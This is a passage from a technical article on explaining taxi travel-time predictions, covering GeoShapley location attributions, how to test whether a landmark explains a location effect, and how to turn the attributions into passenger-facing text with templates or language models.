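As before, $S$ is a set of other known inputs and $f$ is the expected prediction. The first bracket is what location adds when input $j$ is known, and the second is what it adds when $j$ is unknown. In the small game with latitude, longitude and hour, location added 180 seconds when the hour was known and 120 when it was unknown, so the difference is 60 seconds. The joint-player calculation divided that difference equally between location and the hour. In the four-part split, location gets 120 seconds, the hour 60 and the interaction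 60.

Programming the method directly from the paper's formulas can give the wrong total, because Li defines $\phi_{GEO}$ with the joint-player formula, which already includes a share of the interactions. In the small game, the formulas give 150, 90 and 30 seconds, which add up to 270 instead of 240. The software avoids this by estimating all the parts in one regression, with a separate column for each interaction.

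For the invented trip, suppose that the drop-off interacts only with the time and weekday, and that this interaction is worth 30 seconds. Half of it was in the drop-off's 110 seconds and half in the 120 for time and weekday. The split then looks like this:

| Part of the prediction | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Base value | 840 |
| Distance | +210 |
| Time and weekday alone | +105 |
| Drop-off alone | +95 |
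| Drop-off together with time and weekday | +30 |
| Pick-up | −15 |
| Temperature | −5 |
| Prediction | 1,260 |

GeoShapley has only one location player, but a taxi trip has two locations. If all four coordinates go into that player, the result describes the two places together and doesn't isolate the effect of the drop-off. A program therefore has to make the drop-off the location player and treat the pick-up as a second group. It also has to run the model many times, which *Improving the Computational Efficiency and Explainability of GeoAggregator* (2025) mentions as a drawback of GeoShapley. With the five groups used here, the amount of computation stays modest.

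### How well the method recovers known effects

Li tested GeoShapley on artificial data, for which the correct answer is known. A formula with five effects determined the outcome at each point on a 50 by 50 grid. One effect depended on location alone, two came from inputs whose influence varied from place to place, one followed a straight line and one followed a U-shaped curve. When Li applied GeoShapley directly to this formula, it recovered all five effects exactly.

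This result confirms the arithmetic, but the test was easy. The formula contained only effects that the split has a term for, and Li drew the inputs at random, independently of location. A taxi model may have learned an effect that depends on location, hour and distance together, which the split has no term for. Distance is also related to location in taxi trips, and because GeoShapley fills in unknown inputs as interventional SHAP does, it evaluates some combinations that never occur.

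Li next added noise to the outcome, trained seven types of model on it and explained each with the same method. The random forest accounted for 91% of the variance in new data, but the effects recovered from it were visibly noisy. A neural network, a support vector machine and a Gaussian process reached 97%, and their effects nearly matched the true ones, so the noise in the random forest's effects must come from the model rather than the explanation method. The taxi ensemble also contains a random forest, so part of a drop-off effect may be noise even if the predicted travel times are accurate on average.

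All the spatial effects in these tests change gradually across the map, but a station might slow traffic on only a few streets. In *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*, Kiv (2026) tested GeoShapley with eleven ways of converting coordinates into inputs. These tests also used smooth artificial effects, and Kiv notes that the best performers might not suit effects that change abruptly. On a small grid, most of the conversions gave values for the harder of two effects that correlated with the true values at about 0.92 to 0.95, and plain coordinates did about as well.

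However, a high correlation can hide a flattened peak. In a global version of Kiv's test with some non-linear effects, plain coordinates and most of the conversions recovered only 76 to 87% of the true range. Kiv also smoothed the estimates across neighbouring points before scoring them. A landmark explanation depends on the peak. For a station, flattening and smoothing would leave that peak in roughly the right place but make it too low and too wide.

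### The city-centre result

When nobody combines the location inputs, their attributions can fail to separate two areas clearly, as the taxi paper shows. Schleibaum and colleagues compared ten test trips from a rectangle in Midtown Manhattan, where they expected the pick-up location to add more time, with ten from a rectangle in Harlem. With LIME, most trips fell on the expected side, but some values from the two groups overlapped. With SHAP, the groups were not clearly separate. Both methods did separate night trips from rush-hour trips and short trips from long ones, where a single input held the relevant information.

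Schleibaum and colleagues suggested explaining the correlated inputs behind this problem jointly or plotting their effect on a map. They tried neither, so we don't know whether a joint contribution would have separated Midtown from Harlem. I think it probably would have helped, though ten trips per group is a small sample, and the models may have learned only a small difference between the two areas.

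Using fewer location inputs would also help, and it doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Li and Peng (2025), in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, compared plain coordinates with up to 200 extra inputs that describe spatial patterns. The models with only coordinates were more accurate on artificial data for a grid and for US counties. The extra inputs were not grid indices, so a taxi company would have to repeat the comparison with its own model.

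### A location effect has no name

Even a perfectly isolated location effect is only a number for a point on the map. It combines everything about the place that the model's other inputs leave out. *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis* (2025) describes it as the influence of context that is hard to measure, such as local history or people's attachment to a place. For taxi trips, the missing context is more ordinary, such as traffic lights, one-way streets, bus lanes and delivery vans.

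Researchers usually name the cause of a location effect by looking at a map. In Li's model of house prices around Seattle, location changed the price by −43% to +123% relative to the base value. Li attributed the high values to large employers such as Amazon, the university, good schools and parks. Other studies of the housing market support these reasons, but the model had no inputs for them, and Li did not check whether the effect peaked at those places. *Measuring Nonlinear Relationships and Spatial Heterogeneity of Influencing Factors on Traffic Crash* (2025) applies the same four-part split to traffic crash density, where it is just as tempting to name a cause from the map.

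A more direct solution is to give the model an input for the suspected cause. Boeing and Zhou do this with traffic signals and turns, so each gets its own contribution in seconds. The taxi model could similarly take the distance from the drop-off to the nearest station as an input, which would at least give the station its own contribution. But the coordinates already determine that distance, so the same effect could be attributed to either input, and the split would depend partly on how the model happened to learn. For a model already in use, it is easier to choose a landmark afterwards and test it.

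### Choosing the landmark

Most research on landmarks is about finding one's way, as in the review *Landmarks in wayfinding* (2021). Much of it also applies to explanations, because a passenger who reads about a place has to recognise it. In *LandmarkLens*, Li, Sechayk and colleagues (2026) summarise a common classification in which a landmark can stand out visually, through its size or colour; cognitively, through what it means to people; or structurally, through its position, for example at a major junction. A main station usually stands out in all three ways.

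Programs can estimate some of this from data. In *Enriching Wayfinding Instructions with Local Landmarks*, Raubal and Winter proposed formal measures of how much an object stands out and used statistical tests on them to extract landmarks from datasets. Nothegger, Winter and Raubal selected objects where a traveller needs them, such as at a turning point, because navigation services otherwise rely on fixed lists of points of interest unrelated to the route. A travel-time explanation needs a landmark at the drop-off or the pick-up.

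One simple way to rank candidates is a weighted sum of the three kinds of prominence, multiplied by a factor $c$ for the situation:

$$\text{score} = c\,(w_1 s_{visual} + w_2 s_{cognitive} + w_3 s_{structural})$$

For wayfinding, $c$ can be visibility, but that would be a mistake here because it can favour a landmark that barely indicates where the trip ends. Suppose that with equal weights a café opposite the drop-off has a prominence of 0.2, the station 150 metres away has 0.8 and a television tower two kilometres away has 0.6. The tower is fully visible from the kerb, while an office block partly hides the station, so their visibilities are 1 and 0.7. The tower then scores highest, with 0.6 against 0.56 for the station. If $c$ measures closeness instead, with 1 for the café, 0.9 for the station and 0.1 for the tower, the station scores highest with 0.72, against 0.2 for the café and 0.06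 for the tower.

These scores leave out familiarity, which differs between readers. A regular passenger may know the café better than the station. A company could infer this from earlier trips, but a landmark that nearly everyone knows is a safer default.

Language models can also choose landmarks. Matsumoto, Nakanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs*, collected human-written directions to restaurants in Japan and linked the landmarks in them to map data. They then gave several models a map of a restaurant's surroundings and asked for the best landmark. GPT-5.2, now an older model, chose the same landmark as the human writer in 55 of 100 test cases when given the map as structured text, and in 40 when given it as an image. A smaller model trained on such examples did so in 54.

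These figures probably understate how useful the choices were. Matsumoto and colleagues reviewed the errors of the smaller trained models and found that many of the "wrong" landmarks were also reasonable, and that different people would have picked different ones. But nobody rated the results, and the maps did not include building heights or signs.

The task also differs from explaining a travel time. The maps covered about 124 metres from edge to edge, with the restaurant in the middle, so a station 150 metres away would not be a candidate. That scale suits a person looking for a door, but a landmark for a travel-time effect has to match the size of the area where the estimate is higher, which may be several blocks. It also needs some plausible relation to traffic. "Near the fountain" may identify the place perfectly without helping the passenger understand the delay.

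Matsumoto and colleagues mention an older approach that seems better suited to this purpose. A program first scores and filters the candidates using map data, and a language model only writes the description. This lets engineers inspect the rule for choosing the landmark and reject candidates that fail a test.

### Testing whether the estimate depends on the landmark

A location effect near a station does not prove that the model responds to anything about the station. I found no published test for this, so I devised the following check, using invented numbers.

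The program first moves the drop-off from cell to cell around the station and runs the model each time. It changes all the inputs that encode the drop-off together and keeps the others fixed. With 50-metre cells, covering the area within 1.2 kilometres of the station takes about 1,800 runs. The program should skip cells with few past drop-offs, such as those on the railway tracks, because the model's estimates there have little basis.

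| Distance of the drop-off from the station | Average estimate at 8 am (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Under 100 m | 1,270 |
| 100–200 m (includes the actual drop-off) | 1,260 |
| 200–400 m | 1,225 |
| 400–800 m | 1,185 |
| 800–1,200 m | 1,160 |

The estimate is 1,260 seconds for the trip's own cell and 1,135 seconds when the program averages over all the background drop-offs in the city. The 125-second gap is larger than the drop-off's Shapley contribution of 110 seconds because the time of day is already known in this comparison, so the gap includes the whole 30-second interaction.

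Moving the drop-off while keeping the trip distance fixed creates trips whose distance doesn't quite match their endpoints. The mismatch hardly matters for moves of a few hundred metres. For larger moves, the program can use only cells about as far from the pick-up as the real drop-off.

In the table, the estimate peaks at the station, as expected if the station affects traffic. It would also peak there if the model had only learned that the city centre is slow and the station happened to be in the middle of it. The program should therefore compare the station with, for example, ten spots in the centre that have similar streets and about as many taxi drop-offs, but no station nearby. It should repeat the comparison at several hours, since a busy station ought to affect traffic more when commuters arrive than in the middle of the night.

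| Hour | Drop-off near the station | Average of ten similar places | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am | 960 | 955 | 5 |
| 8 am | 1,260 | 1,210 | 50 |
| 1 pm | 1,180 | 1,155 | 25 |
| 6 pm | 1,275 | 1,230 | 45 |

At 8 am, the similar places are 75 seconds above the city-wide average of 1,135, so only 50 of the 125 seconds are particular to the area around the station. This gap almost disappears at night and returns in both rush hours, which is consistent with the station's traffic causing it. A gap of the same size at every hour would suggest a permanent cause, such as a one-way system that forces taxis to go around the block.

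The 50-second gap could still be an accident of the training data. One check is to run the same comparison for about 200 other central places. If 40 of them have gaps of 50 seconds or more, the station's gap is not unusual. This check is particularly important if the program picked the landmark after finding the peak, because in a dense city every peak is next to something with a name. Another check is to retrain the model on resampled trips, as Li did for the house prices, and see how much the gap varies. If the range of gaps includes zero, the app should not single out the station.

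Even if the station explanation passes all of these tests, the effect could still come from a bus terminal next door. If most other stations have a similar gap at commuting times, the station explanation becomes more convincing than one based on a single bus terminal.

*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) presents the closest published method, which also moves places while the other inputs stay fixed. For a model of ride-hailing demand in Chicago, the paper groups the city's census tracts into 160 areas. In each of 4,000 combinations, 8 to 16 areas receive the coordinates of other, randomly chosen areas. A regression on the model's predictions estimates how much each area's true position raises or lowers the average prediction. The paper applies the same method to house prices in Seattle and crime in Hull.

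In Hull, Mohammadi and Aslansefat compared the result with an expert's marking of the parts of the city most informative about crime. Of the 20 areas to which the model was most sensitive, 16 were in the marked parts, compared with about seven expected by chance. Across all 168 areas, the agreement was much weaker, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method measures the response to moves across the whole city, not a peak around one spot, and they did not test named landmarks. They also caution that relocation can create combinations rarely seen in the data and that their results do not establish causal effects.

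Their Hull model predicted crime equally well with and without coordinates, presumably because its other inputs included each area's recent crime figures. Yet the map of its sensitivity to location still has distinct concentrations in the centre and along the river. Anyone writing about landmarks should therefore also check first that the model gets worse without the location. The ambulance model in *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* would pass this check easily, since shuffling the destinations roughly quadrupled its average error. However, it receives locations only as areas, so it could support a statement about a district but not about a particular station.

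### Matching the words to the result

An explanation should use "because of the station" only when there is evidence for that claim about traffic. Otherwise, it can use "near the station" to describe where the drop-off is.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A positive location effect, and a station close by | "About 2 minutes for the drop-off area (near the main station)" |
| The estimate peaks around the station | "Our estimates are higher for drop-offs around the main station" |
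| The peak exceeds that of similar places and grows in the rush hour | "Our estimates are higher around the main station than in similar parts of the centre, especially in the rush hour" |
| Recorded trips of similar length and hour take longer if they end there | "Trips ending around the main station tend to take longer" |
| Recorded trips speed up when the station closes, but trips to similar places do not | "Trips here take longer because of the station" |

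The first three rows are about the model, so a company can check them by running it. The last two are about the road, and checking them requires records of real trips. The words "tend to" make "Trips ending around the station tend to take longer" sound more cautious than it is, since it is still a claim about real trips and not just the model's estimates. The company can easily test it by comparing the recorded durations of past trips that left at similar times and covered similar distances.

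A causal claim needs evidence closer to an experiment. During a rail strike, for instance, the station is quiet while the surrounding streets stay the same. If taxis then reach the area two minutes faster than usual, and trips to the ten similar places don't speed up, the station is a reasonable explanation. The model can't supply this evidence because it has no input for strikes.

Even with the most modest wording, "2 minutes for a drop-off near the main station", many passengers will think the station is the reason for the 2 minutes, because they will see no other reason for the app to mention it. Putting the landmark in brackets after "drop-off area", as in the first row, makes it look more like an address, but whether readers notice the difference is an open question. For the invented trip, the third wording is accurate but too long for a phone, so I would use the second and leave out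 the comparison with other parts of the centre.

The number also has to match the comparison the sentence makes. The drop-off contributes 110 seconds relative to an average trip, but the area around the station adds only 50 seconds relative to similar places at 8 am. "The area around the station adds about two minutes" therefore fits the comparison with an average trip, but "two minutes more than elsewhere in the centre" would be wrong.

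### A sentence or a map

A map avoids the need to choose a name. It can shade the areas where the model expects longer trips and mark the drop-off, so the passenger sees whether the slow area is one junction or half the city. Schleibaum and colleagues suggested such a map for the pick-up. A map would suit drivers better than passengers, since a driver deciding where to wait wants to compare many places. People acting as taxi drivers have used a heatmap in ADESSE, an advice system that a later section describes.

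A map shows many estimates at once, and some of them may be weak. Mohammadi and Aslansefat warn that unstable values can look like meaningful geographic patterns when plotted. Their Seattle map has a coloured dot for every house sale, but there are only 100 separate estimates for the 16,581 sales in the data, because all the houses in a group share one value. Li's maps partly address this problem by colouring a location grey if its 95% interval includes zero. A taxi app could do the same and draw areas no smaller than those it has separate estimates for.

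A map of the drop-off effect alone would also leave out the 30 seconds that depend on the time, showing only the 95 that apply at any hour. To include those 30 seconds, the app would have to redraw the map for each departure time, or show only the current hour and say so. It is easier to mention the hour in a sentence.

When a passenger asks one question about a trip, I would start with a sentence that names the landmark. Passengers who tap on the sentence would then see a map of how far the effect extends.

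### Private destinations and unfamiliar cities

A landmark can reveal more than a coordinate because people understand it at a glance. The words "near the fertility clinic" in a message to the driver, or on a phone that others can see, expose the purpose of a trip. The nearest landmark is often the destination itself, so a program that ranks landmarks only by distance will regularly reveal private destinations. The program should choose from a list of public places, such as stations, bridges and large squares, and use the district's name if none is close enough.

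The explanation also relies on data from other people's trips. If only two past trips ended in a cell, a statement about that cell may describe the habits of one resident. Requiring a minimum number of trips per cell reduces this risk and removes the cells with the least reliable estimates.

Coarser locations protect passengers' privacy better but make it harder to test whether a landmark explains a location effect. Schleibaum, Müller and Sester (2021) note in *Enhancing Expressiveness of Models for Static Route-Free Estimation of Time of Arrival* that the New York taxi data include exact locations only for older trips. A company that trains on zones instead of points cannot check whether the effect peaks 150 metres from a station, so its explanations should name the zone rather than the station.

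Regular passengers may find the explanation too obvious, but a visitor who has just arrived won't recognize a local name such as "by the old brewery". In their Tokyo study, Li and colleagues asked ten people with a good sense of direction and ten with a poor one to move through street images in virtual reality and point out features that would help a first-time visitor. The good navigators more often mentioned lasting features such as signs and permanent shop names, while the poor navigators more often chose things like campaign posters and parked bicycles.

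The study measured what people would recommend to visitors, and no visitor tried to follow the advice, but it still supports choosing lasting, clearly marked places. Adding the type of place also helps in a travel-time explanation, because someone who has never heard the station's name can understand "the main railway station". A visitor may also know the airport or their own hotel, but using the hotel would require personal data, and a hotel far from the drop-off would be a poor reference point.

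I found no published system, including in work from 2025 and 2026, that has tested landmark-linked attributions with users. Schleibaum and colleagues only proposed the idea. Matsumoto and colleagues compared landmark choices with human-written directions, and Mohammadi and Aslansefat compared their areas with one expert's. Li and colleagues tested a system that highlights landmarks with eight people who had a poor sense of direction. With the highlights, participants recognised more scenes and drew nearly twice as many landmarks on their map sketches, but did not choose the correct route more often. They were learning their way around a neighbourhood, not trying to understand why a taxi ride would take 21 minutes.

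## Writing statements with templates

The invented trip now has five contributions, one for each group of inputs, and a phrase for its drop-off, "near the main station". A template can turn these into sentences. A program follows prewritten rules to select which contributions to mention, put them in order, choose words for their direction and size, and fill the template's gaps. It should also account for the contributions it leaves out, because readers will otherwise assume that the stated reasons explain the whole estimate.

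### How describe() writes an explanation

The function describe() in iBreakDown, a package for the statistical language R, follows these steps. It takes either SHAP values or the package's own faster approximation of them. Izdebski explains in *Tell Me a Story* that the function is for experts in other fields, who may find charts of contributions hard to read. Each text has an introduction, an argument and a summary, a structure that Izdebski borrowed from competitive debating.

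The introduction compares the prediction with the average. According to the code in iBreakDown's *Generates Textual Explanations for Predictive Models*, the function describes a prediction as higher or lower than average if the gap exceeds 15% of the average, and as close otherwise. For an average trip of 840 seconds, every estimate between about 12 and 16 minutes would be "close". Users can change this threshold, which can change what the text says. In an example from iBreakDown's *Explanations in natural language*, a model predicts a 0.151 chance of survival for a man on the Titanic, against an average of 0.323. The text describes his chance as lower than average at the default setting, but as "close to the average model prediction" at a threshold of 1, even though it is less than half the average.

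For the argument, the function sorts the contributions by absolute size, takes the first three and writes "increases" or "decreases" according to the sign. With the option for numbers on, the text for this man lists gender (−0.099), country (−0.034) and age (−0.031), and ends with "The contribution of all other variables is -0.008." The four numbers add up to the gap between 0.323 and 0.151, so a reader can check them.

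That option is off by default, and without it the text is wrong. The text lists only gender but still gives −0.008 for all other variables, when the correct figure is −0.073. One line of the code keeps one variable where it should keep three, while the summary still subtracts all three. In the sample that Izdebski printed, the function listed three. For the invented trip, the default text would list only the distance and give −20 seconds for everything else, when everything else actually adds 210 seconds, as much as the distance does. An analyst with a chart on the same screen might notice the mistake, but a passenger would have no chart to check.

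Izdebski also points out that the program can't supply the reason that connects an input to the prediction. A young age is a convincing reason for survival on the Titanic because people let children into the lifeboats first, but the attribution vector doesn't contain that information. Izdebski expected readers to make the connection themselves, and to doubt the model if they couldn't. That may be optimistic for passengers, because the lay readers whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed often made up an answer when an explanation left something out.

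### Selecting the reasons

A program can name the largest contributions, in order, until they cover 90% of the total absolute contribution, instead of always naming three. The total absolute contribution is the sum of all contributions, ignoring their signs. For the five groups of the invented trip, it is 210 + 120 + 110 + 15 + 5 = 460 seconds, and 90% of that is 414. The three largest contributions add up to 440, so both rules select the same reasons. The rules select different reasons if the program uses the original eight inputs.

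| Rule | Eight separate inputs | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest | Distance, time of day, drop-off latitude (80% of the total) | Distance, time and weekday, drop-off (96%) |
| At least 90% | The same three, drop-off longitude, and either weekday or pick-up latitude (94%) | The same three (96%) |

If the inputs are kept separate, the top-three rule includes the drop-off's latitude but omits its longitude. The 90% rule needs a fifth reason because the first four fall three seconds short, but two inputs tie for fifth place with +20 and −20. The program should therefore combine the inputs before it selects any.

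Even with groups, the rules give different results on other trips. Suppose the distance contributes +400 seconds and the other four groups contribute +15, +10, −10 and −5. The 90% rule selects only the distance, while the top-three rule adds two reasons that hardly matter. If all five groups contribute 100 seconds each, the top-three rule omits 40% of the total, while the 90% rule lists all five.

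Under the 90% rule, the omitted contributions can never add up to more than a tenth of the total, or 46 seconds for the invented trip. The top-three rule has no such limit, so a small remainder in its summary could combine large contributions of opposite sign, such as +100 and −100. A reasonable compromise is to aim for 90% but name no more than three reasons, and none below 30 seconds. If the omitted reasons are large and opposed, the explanation can include a note that they roughly cancel out.

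Some templates also filter features by whether they support the prediction. The template in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, names up to three kinds of shape that support the prediction and omits every kind that counts against it. According to the paper, writing by rule keeps the text strictly faithful to the Shapley values. Each statement may well agree with those values, but a reader can't tell whether the evidence was one-sided or nearly balanced.

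*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that gives the prediction, lists the supporting inputs in order of importance and puts the opposing inputs in a second sentence. In the paper's example, a model bases its prediction that a customer will leave a phone company on a monthly contract, high monthly charges and two other inputs. The second sentence adds that below-average total charges "detracted from this prediction".

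They used this template to test the choice of inputs. One version of each model used the five most informative inputs, and the other used five informative ones that people had also rated as easy to understand. The models were about equally accurate. When 60 people compared pairs of explanations, they said they understood the second kind better in 185 of 300 choices for the phone company's model and 200 of 300 for a medical model. Another group, who rated the texts one at a time, gave both kinds similar scores. Neither group had to answer questions about the predictions, so the results show a preference but don't show that people understood the second kind better.

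### From seconds to minutes

Passengers plan in minutes, but rounding each contribution separately can break the sum.

| Part | Seconds | Nearest half-minute | Nearest minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | +210 | +3½ | +4 |
| Time and weekday | +120 | +2 | +2 |
| Drop-off | +110 | +2 | +2 |
| Everything else | −20 | −½ | 0 |
| Sum of the rounded parts | | +7 | +8 |
| Actual difference from the average | +420 | +7 | +7 |

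In whole minutes, the reasons add up to eight, but the estimate is only seven minutes above the average. Using half-minutes happens to give the right total here, as long as the text includes "everything else". Without it, the reasons add up to 7½ minutes.

The program should add up the seconds before rounding, then compare the sum of the rounded parts with the rounded total. If they differ, it can adjust the part it rounded most, or give the total in numbers and the reasons in words. Writing "about" before each number is honest, but a careful reader can still notice that the parts don't add up to the total.

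### When the error exceeds the reasons

In the invented trip, only one of the five contributions, that of distance, is larger than the taxi model's average error of 169 seconds. Telling a passenger that the time of day accounts for two minutes may seem absurd when the whole estimate could easily be off by three.

However, the contributions and the error describe different things. If $y$ is the actual travel time and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the model missed, then

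$$y = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M + \varepsilon$$

The contributions divide up the estimate exactly, even if $\varepsilon$ is large. If the ride takes 25 minutes, it is still true that the time and weekday accounted for two of the 21 minutes that the app showed. Similarly, an itemised repair quote correctly breaks down the quoted price even if the repair ends up costing more.

A model can learn average effects well even if its errors on single trips are large. A driver's journey home may vary by several minutes from day to day, yet after a few hundred journeys the driver can tell that Fridays are a minute slower. If the errors on single trips are independent and have a standard deviation of 200 seconds, the average of 400 of them has a standard deviation of only $200/\sqrt{400} = 10$ seconds. Errors that all the trips share don't average out. If there were roadworks outside the station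 throughout the training period, the model will have learned their effect as if it were permanent.

The passenger still needs to know the error, because when to leave depends on the actual travel time. Someone whose train departs in 24 minutes might rely on an estimate of 21. Adding and subtracting the average error of 169 seconds would not give a suitable range, because the estimates for many trips are off by more than that. Longer trips probably also have larger errors. The taxi model's errors came to about 20% of total travel time, which would be more than four minutes on a 21-minute ride.

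A company can get a better range from its records by looking up how long past trips with a similar estimate took. For the invented trip, suppose that eight in ten of those past trips took between 16 and 28 minutes. The app should show this range next to the estimate, before the reasons.

Giving every reason its own range would probably be too much. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) used simulations, interviews and user tests to study explanations for models with uncertain inputs. It reports benefits from moderately suppressing the uncertainty of attributions and concerns about showing it. Most of the taxi model's error probably comes from conditions it has no inputs for, rather than from uncertain inputs, but a passenger with five ranges to read would face a similar burden.

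### Words for size, direction and cause

Readers don't agree on what words like "slightly" mean, although a template that uses them in place of "2 minutes" looks friendlier and makes no claim to precision. *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) took its wording from an older scale that assigns phrases to differences in probability. On this scale, an event with a probability of 0.8 is "a great deal more likely" than one with 0.4. The scale's phrases matched the ones people used 72% of the time. The paper merged two of the scale's middle phrases after a small pilot study and printed the percentages in brackets after the words.

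For travel times, the right word also depends on the length of the trip, since two minutes is slight on a ride to the airport but a lot on a five-minute trip. Any cut-off also gives some nearly equal contributions different words, such as 59 and 61 seconds if "slightly" ends at 60. The number is usually better, since "2 minutes" is as short as "slightly" and much clearer. Words are more useful where the numbers don't support a ranking, as with "about equally" for the drop-off and the time and day.

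It must also be clear what a size word describes. The template in *MorphoSHAP* can produce the phrase "a large complex structure". Here "large" describes how much of the image the shape covers, but a reader could easily think the shape had a large effect. "A long distance adds 3½ minutes" avoids this problem because "long" clearly describes the distance.

Opposing contributions need their own template. Suppose that for a long trip in the middle of the night, the distance adds 200 seconds to the estimate and the time of night subtracts 170, so that the estimate of 14½ minutes is only half a minute above the average. A template with only the words "about average" would suggest that nothing about the trip was unusual. According to its documentation, iBreakDown distinguishes this case from one in which no input matters much by checking whether the largest contribution exceeds one and a half times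 the gap between the prediction and the average. Here the threshold is 45 seconds, and 200 is far above it. However, the code produces the same wording in both cases. A more useful sentence would be: "About as long as an average trip: 3½ minutes more for the distance, but 3 minutes less for the time of night."

Verbs can make a correct number misleading. Even "The rush hour adds 2 minutes to our estimate" suggests that leaving at a quieter time would lower the estimate by two minutes, but leaving at 3 am would lower it by five. "Because" has the same problem. In Rossberg and colleagues' example, the customer "is predicted to change companies because" of the contract, and a reader might naturally conclude that a different contract would keep the customer.

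Saying that the time and day "account for" two of the seven extra minutes is safer, because it describes how the minutes are divided without implying what would happen if the time or day changed. The word "for", as in "2 minutes for the time and day", does the same in less space.

### A passenger's text and a driver's text

These choices lead to the following text for the passenger:

> We estimate 21 minutes. Most rides like this take 16 to 28. The estimate is 7 minutes above our average: about 3½ for the distance, 2 for the time and day, and 2 for the drop-off area (near the main station), minus ½ for everything else.

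A passenger in a hurry can stop after the second sentence. The rest is for someone who wonders why the estimate is so high.

A driver reads such texts many times a day and can learn a more compact format:

> We estimate that your trip will take 21 minutes. About 8 in 10 trips like this take between 16 and 28 minutes. The estimate starts from the average trip, which takes 14 minutes. The distance adds 3½ minutes, traveling at 8 am on a weekday adds 2, the drop-off near the main station adds 2, and other factors subtract ½. The estimate does not include live traffic or road closures.

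The last sentence matters more to the driver, who may know that a bridge is closed and can correct the estimate. Passengers could use the warning too, but fewer would know what to do with it. The driver's text could also show input values next to their averages, for example "5.3 km, average 3.2". *Improving Explanations* (2026) does this to show how a case compares with others. Averages are useful for distances but not for latitudes.

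### When the reader expected something else

Both texts start from the average trip, but the reader may have expected a different number. Maruf and colleagues tested explanations that directly address such expectations. They worked with decision trees, which make predictions through a series of checks on the inputs. A basic explanation of a tree's prediction lists the results of the checks that led to it.

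Their program looks for an input value that would lead people to expect a different prediction. In one example, a model that allocates places at a childcare centre gives priority to a family that already has good childcare, although 54% of such families go on the waiting list and only 11% get priority. The template starts with the expectation ("From the data, one might expect ...") and then adds that, among families with equally demanding jobs and a child in average health, those with good childcare almost always get priority. Other versions cover an input that seems relevant but had no effect on the prediction.

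In the first study, 83 people guessed the outcome of several cases from either the childcare data or a phone company's data. They then saw the model's prediction with a basic and a contrastive explanation side by side. For childcare, they preferred the contrastive text in 112 judgements and the basic one in 45. For the phone company, they preferred the contrastive text in 117 judgements and the basic one in 78, but the preference for contrastive text appeared only when the prediction differed from the participant's guess. When the childcare prediction matched their guess, participants found more irrelevant or misleading material in the contrastive texts. The least successful contrastive version confirmed the expected outcome and explained that some input had played no part. For the phone company, participants preferred this version in 14 judgements and the basic text in 20.

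The contrastive texts were also about twice as long, averaging 60 words against 29. Maruf and colleagues argue that length can't explain everything, since some of the long versions did no better than the short ones. Participants also saw the relevant percentages before they guessed, so part of their expectation came from the study itself. They rated how well the texts helped them understand, but their understanding wasn't tested.

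In the second study, 89 people played patients whose risk of heart disease a model had predicted, and chose follow-up questions. The question of what would change the prediction ranked first when their goal was to understand the model or change the prediction, and second when it was to keep the prediction. When the goal was to change the prediction, they rated the answer's usefulness at 6.27 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the basic explanation. But each goal came with a different patient, so the patient's details may have influenced the choices.

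A taxi app can't copy the method directly. In a decision tree, an input is either on the path or not, while an attribution vector gives nearly every input some contribution, so the app would need a threshold for "no effect". The basic idea still carries over if the app changes the background set to match the expectation. Suppose that the model's estimates for trips of the same length as the invented one average 17 minutes. With those trips as the background, the distance contributes nothing, and the remaining 240 seconds might split into 130 for the time and day, 125 for the drop-off and −15 for everything else. The text would be:

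> Our estimates for trips of this length average 17 minutes. This estimate is 4 minutes longer, with about 2 minutes added for the time and day and 2 for the drop-off area (near the main station).

This is no longer than the passenger's original explanation, and it answers someone who thinks 21 minutes is a lot for such a short ride. Maruf and colleagues' results suggest using this kind of explanation only when the estimate is likely to surprise the passenger. To judge this, the app could compare the estimate with a commuter's earlier rides, but it has to guess for a new customer.

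### What the rules guarantee and what they cost

A template always produces the same text from the same attribution vector, and a developer can trace every number to its source. The company can also check all the wordings in advance. With five groups, at most three named reasons and two possible directions for each, there are 131 combinations, ignoring the order of the reasons and the specific numbers. Three openings (longer, shorter or about average) bring the total to fewer than 400 texts, which one person could read in a day.

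The rules can still contain a mistake, which a template repeats for every reader. The faulty default text in iBreakDown matches its code but contradicts the attribution vector. An automatic test would have caught this by checking that the contributions of the named inputs plus the stated remainder equal the gap between the prediction and the average. The company should run that test on the finished text as well as on the numbers that go into it.

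Templates can also express only what someone planned for. In the invented trip, 30 seconds arise only from the combination of the drop-off and the time of day. Mentioning them would take a separate pattern, as would answering a passenger's follow-up question. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes template texts as controllable but often rigid and unnatural, and language model texts as more fluent but harder to control. Rigidity may even help a commuter who sees the same two sentences every morning, since only the numbers change.

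Templates need more work after the first version. Even short ones can produce grammatical errors. iBreakDown prints "The most important variable that decrease the prediction is gender" because its code adjusts the noun and "is" to the number of variables but not "decrease". Translation adds more problems. In German, for example, the article before a landmark depends on the noun's gender, so a list of names isn't enough. Every new input also needs a phrase, and changes to the model can make old phrases false. If the engineers add live traffic to the taxi model, someone has to delete "No live traffic" from the driver's text.

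## Writing statements with a language model and checking them

Templates cover only the cases that someone planned for. A language model can write about almost any attribution vector, including one in which two large contributions nearly cancel out, and it gets the German articles right. But it may also mention roadworks, which are not an input to the taxi model. Researchers who use language models for this task therefore usually get the numbers from an attribution method such as SHAP and use the language model only to put them into words. A checker can then compare the resulting text, called a narrative, with the attribution vector.

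Without the attribution vector, a language model can still explain a travel time convincingly. Given only the trip's details and the estimate of 21 minutes, it would probably mention the rush hour for any weekday trip at 8 am, because people talk about traffic that way. The passenger would get a sensible guess about city traffic that might have nothing to do with how the taxi model arrived at its estimate.

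### What the prompt has to contain

The language model knows nothing about the trip except what is in the prompt, and it may fill any gap with a guess. For the invented trip, the prompt needs roughly the following:

| Item | Content for the invented trip |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 21 minutes; most rides like this take 16 to 28 |
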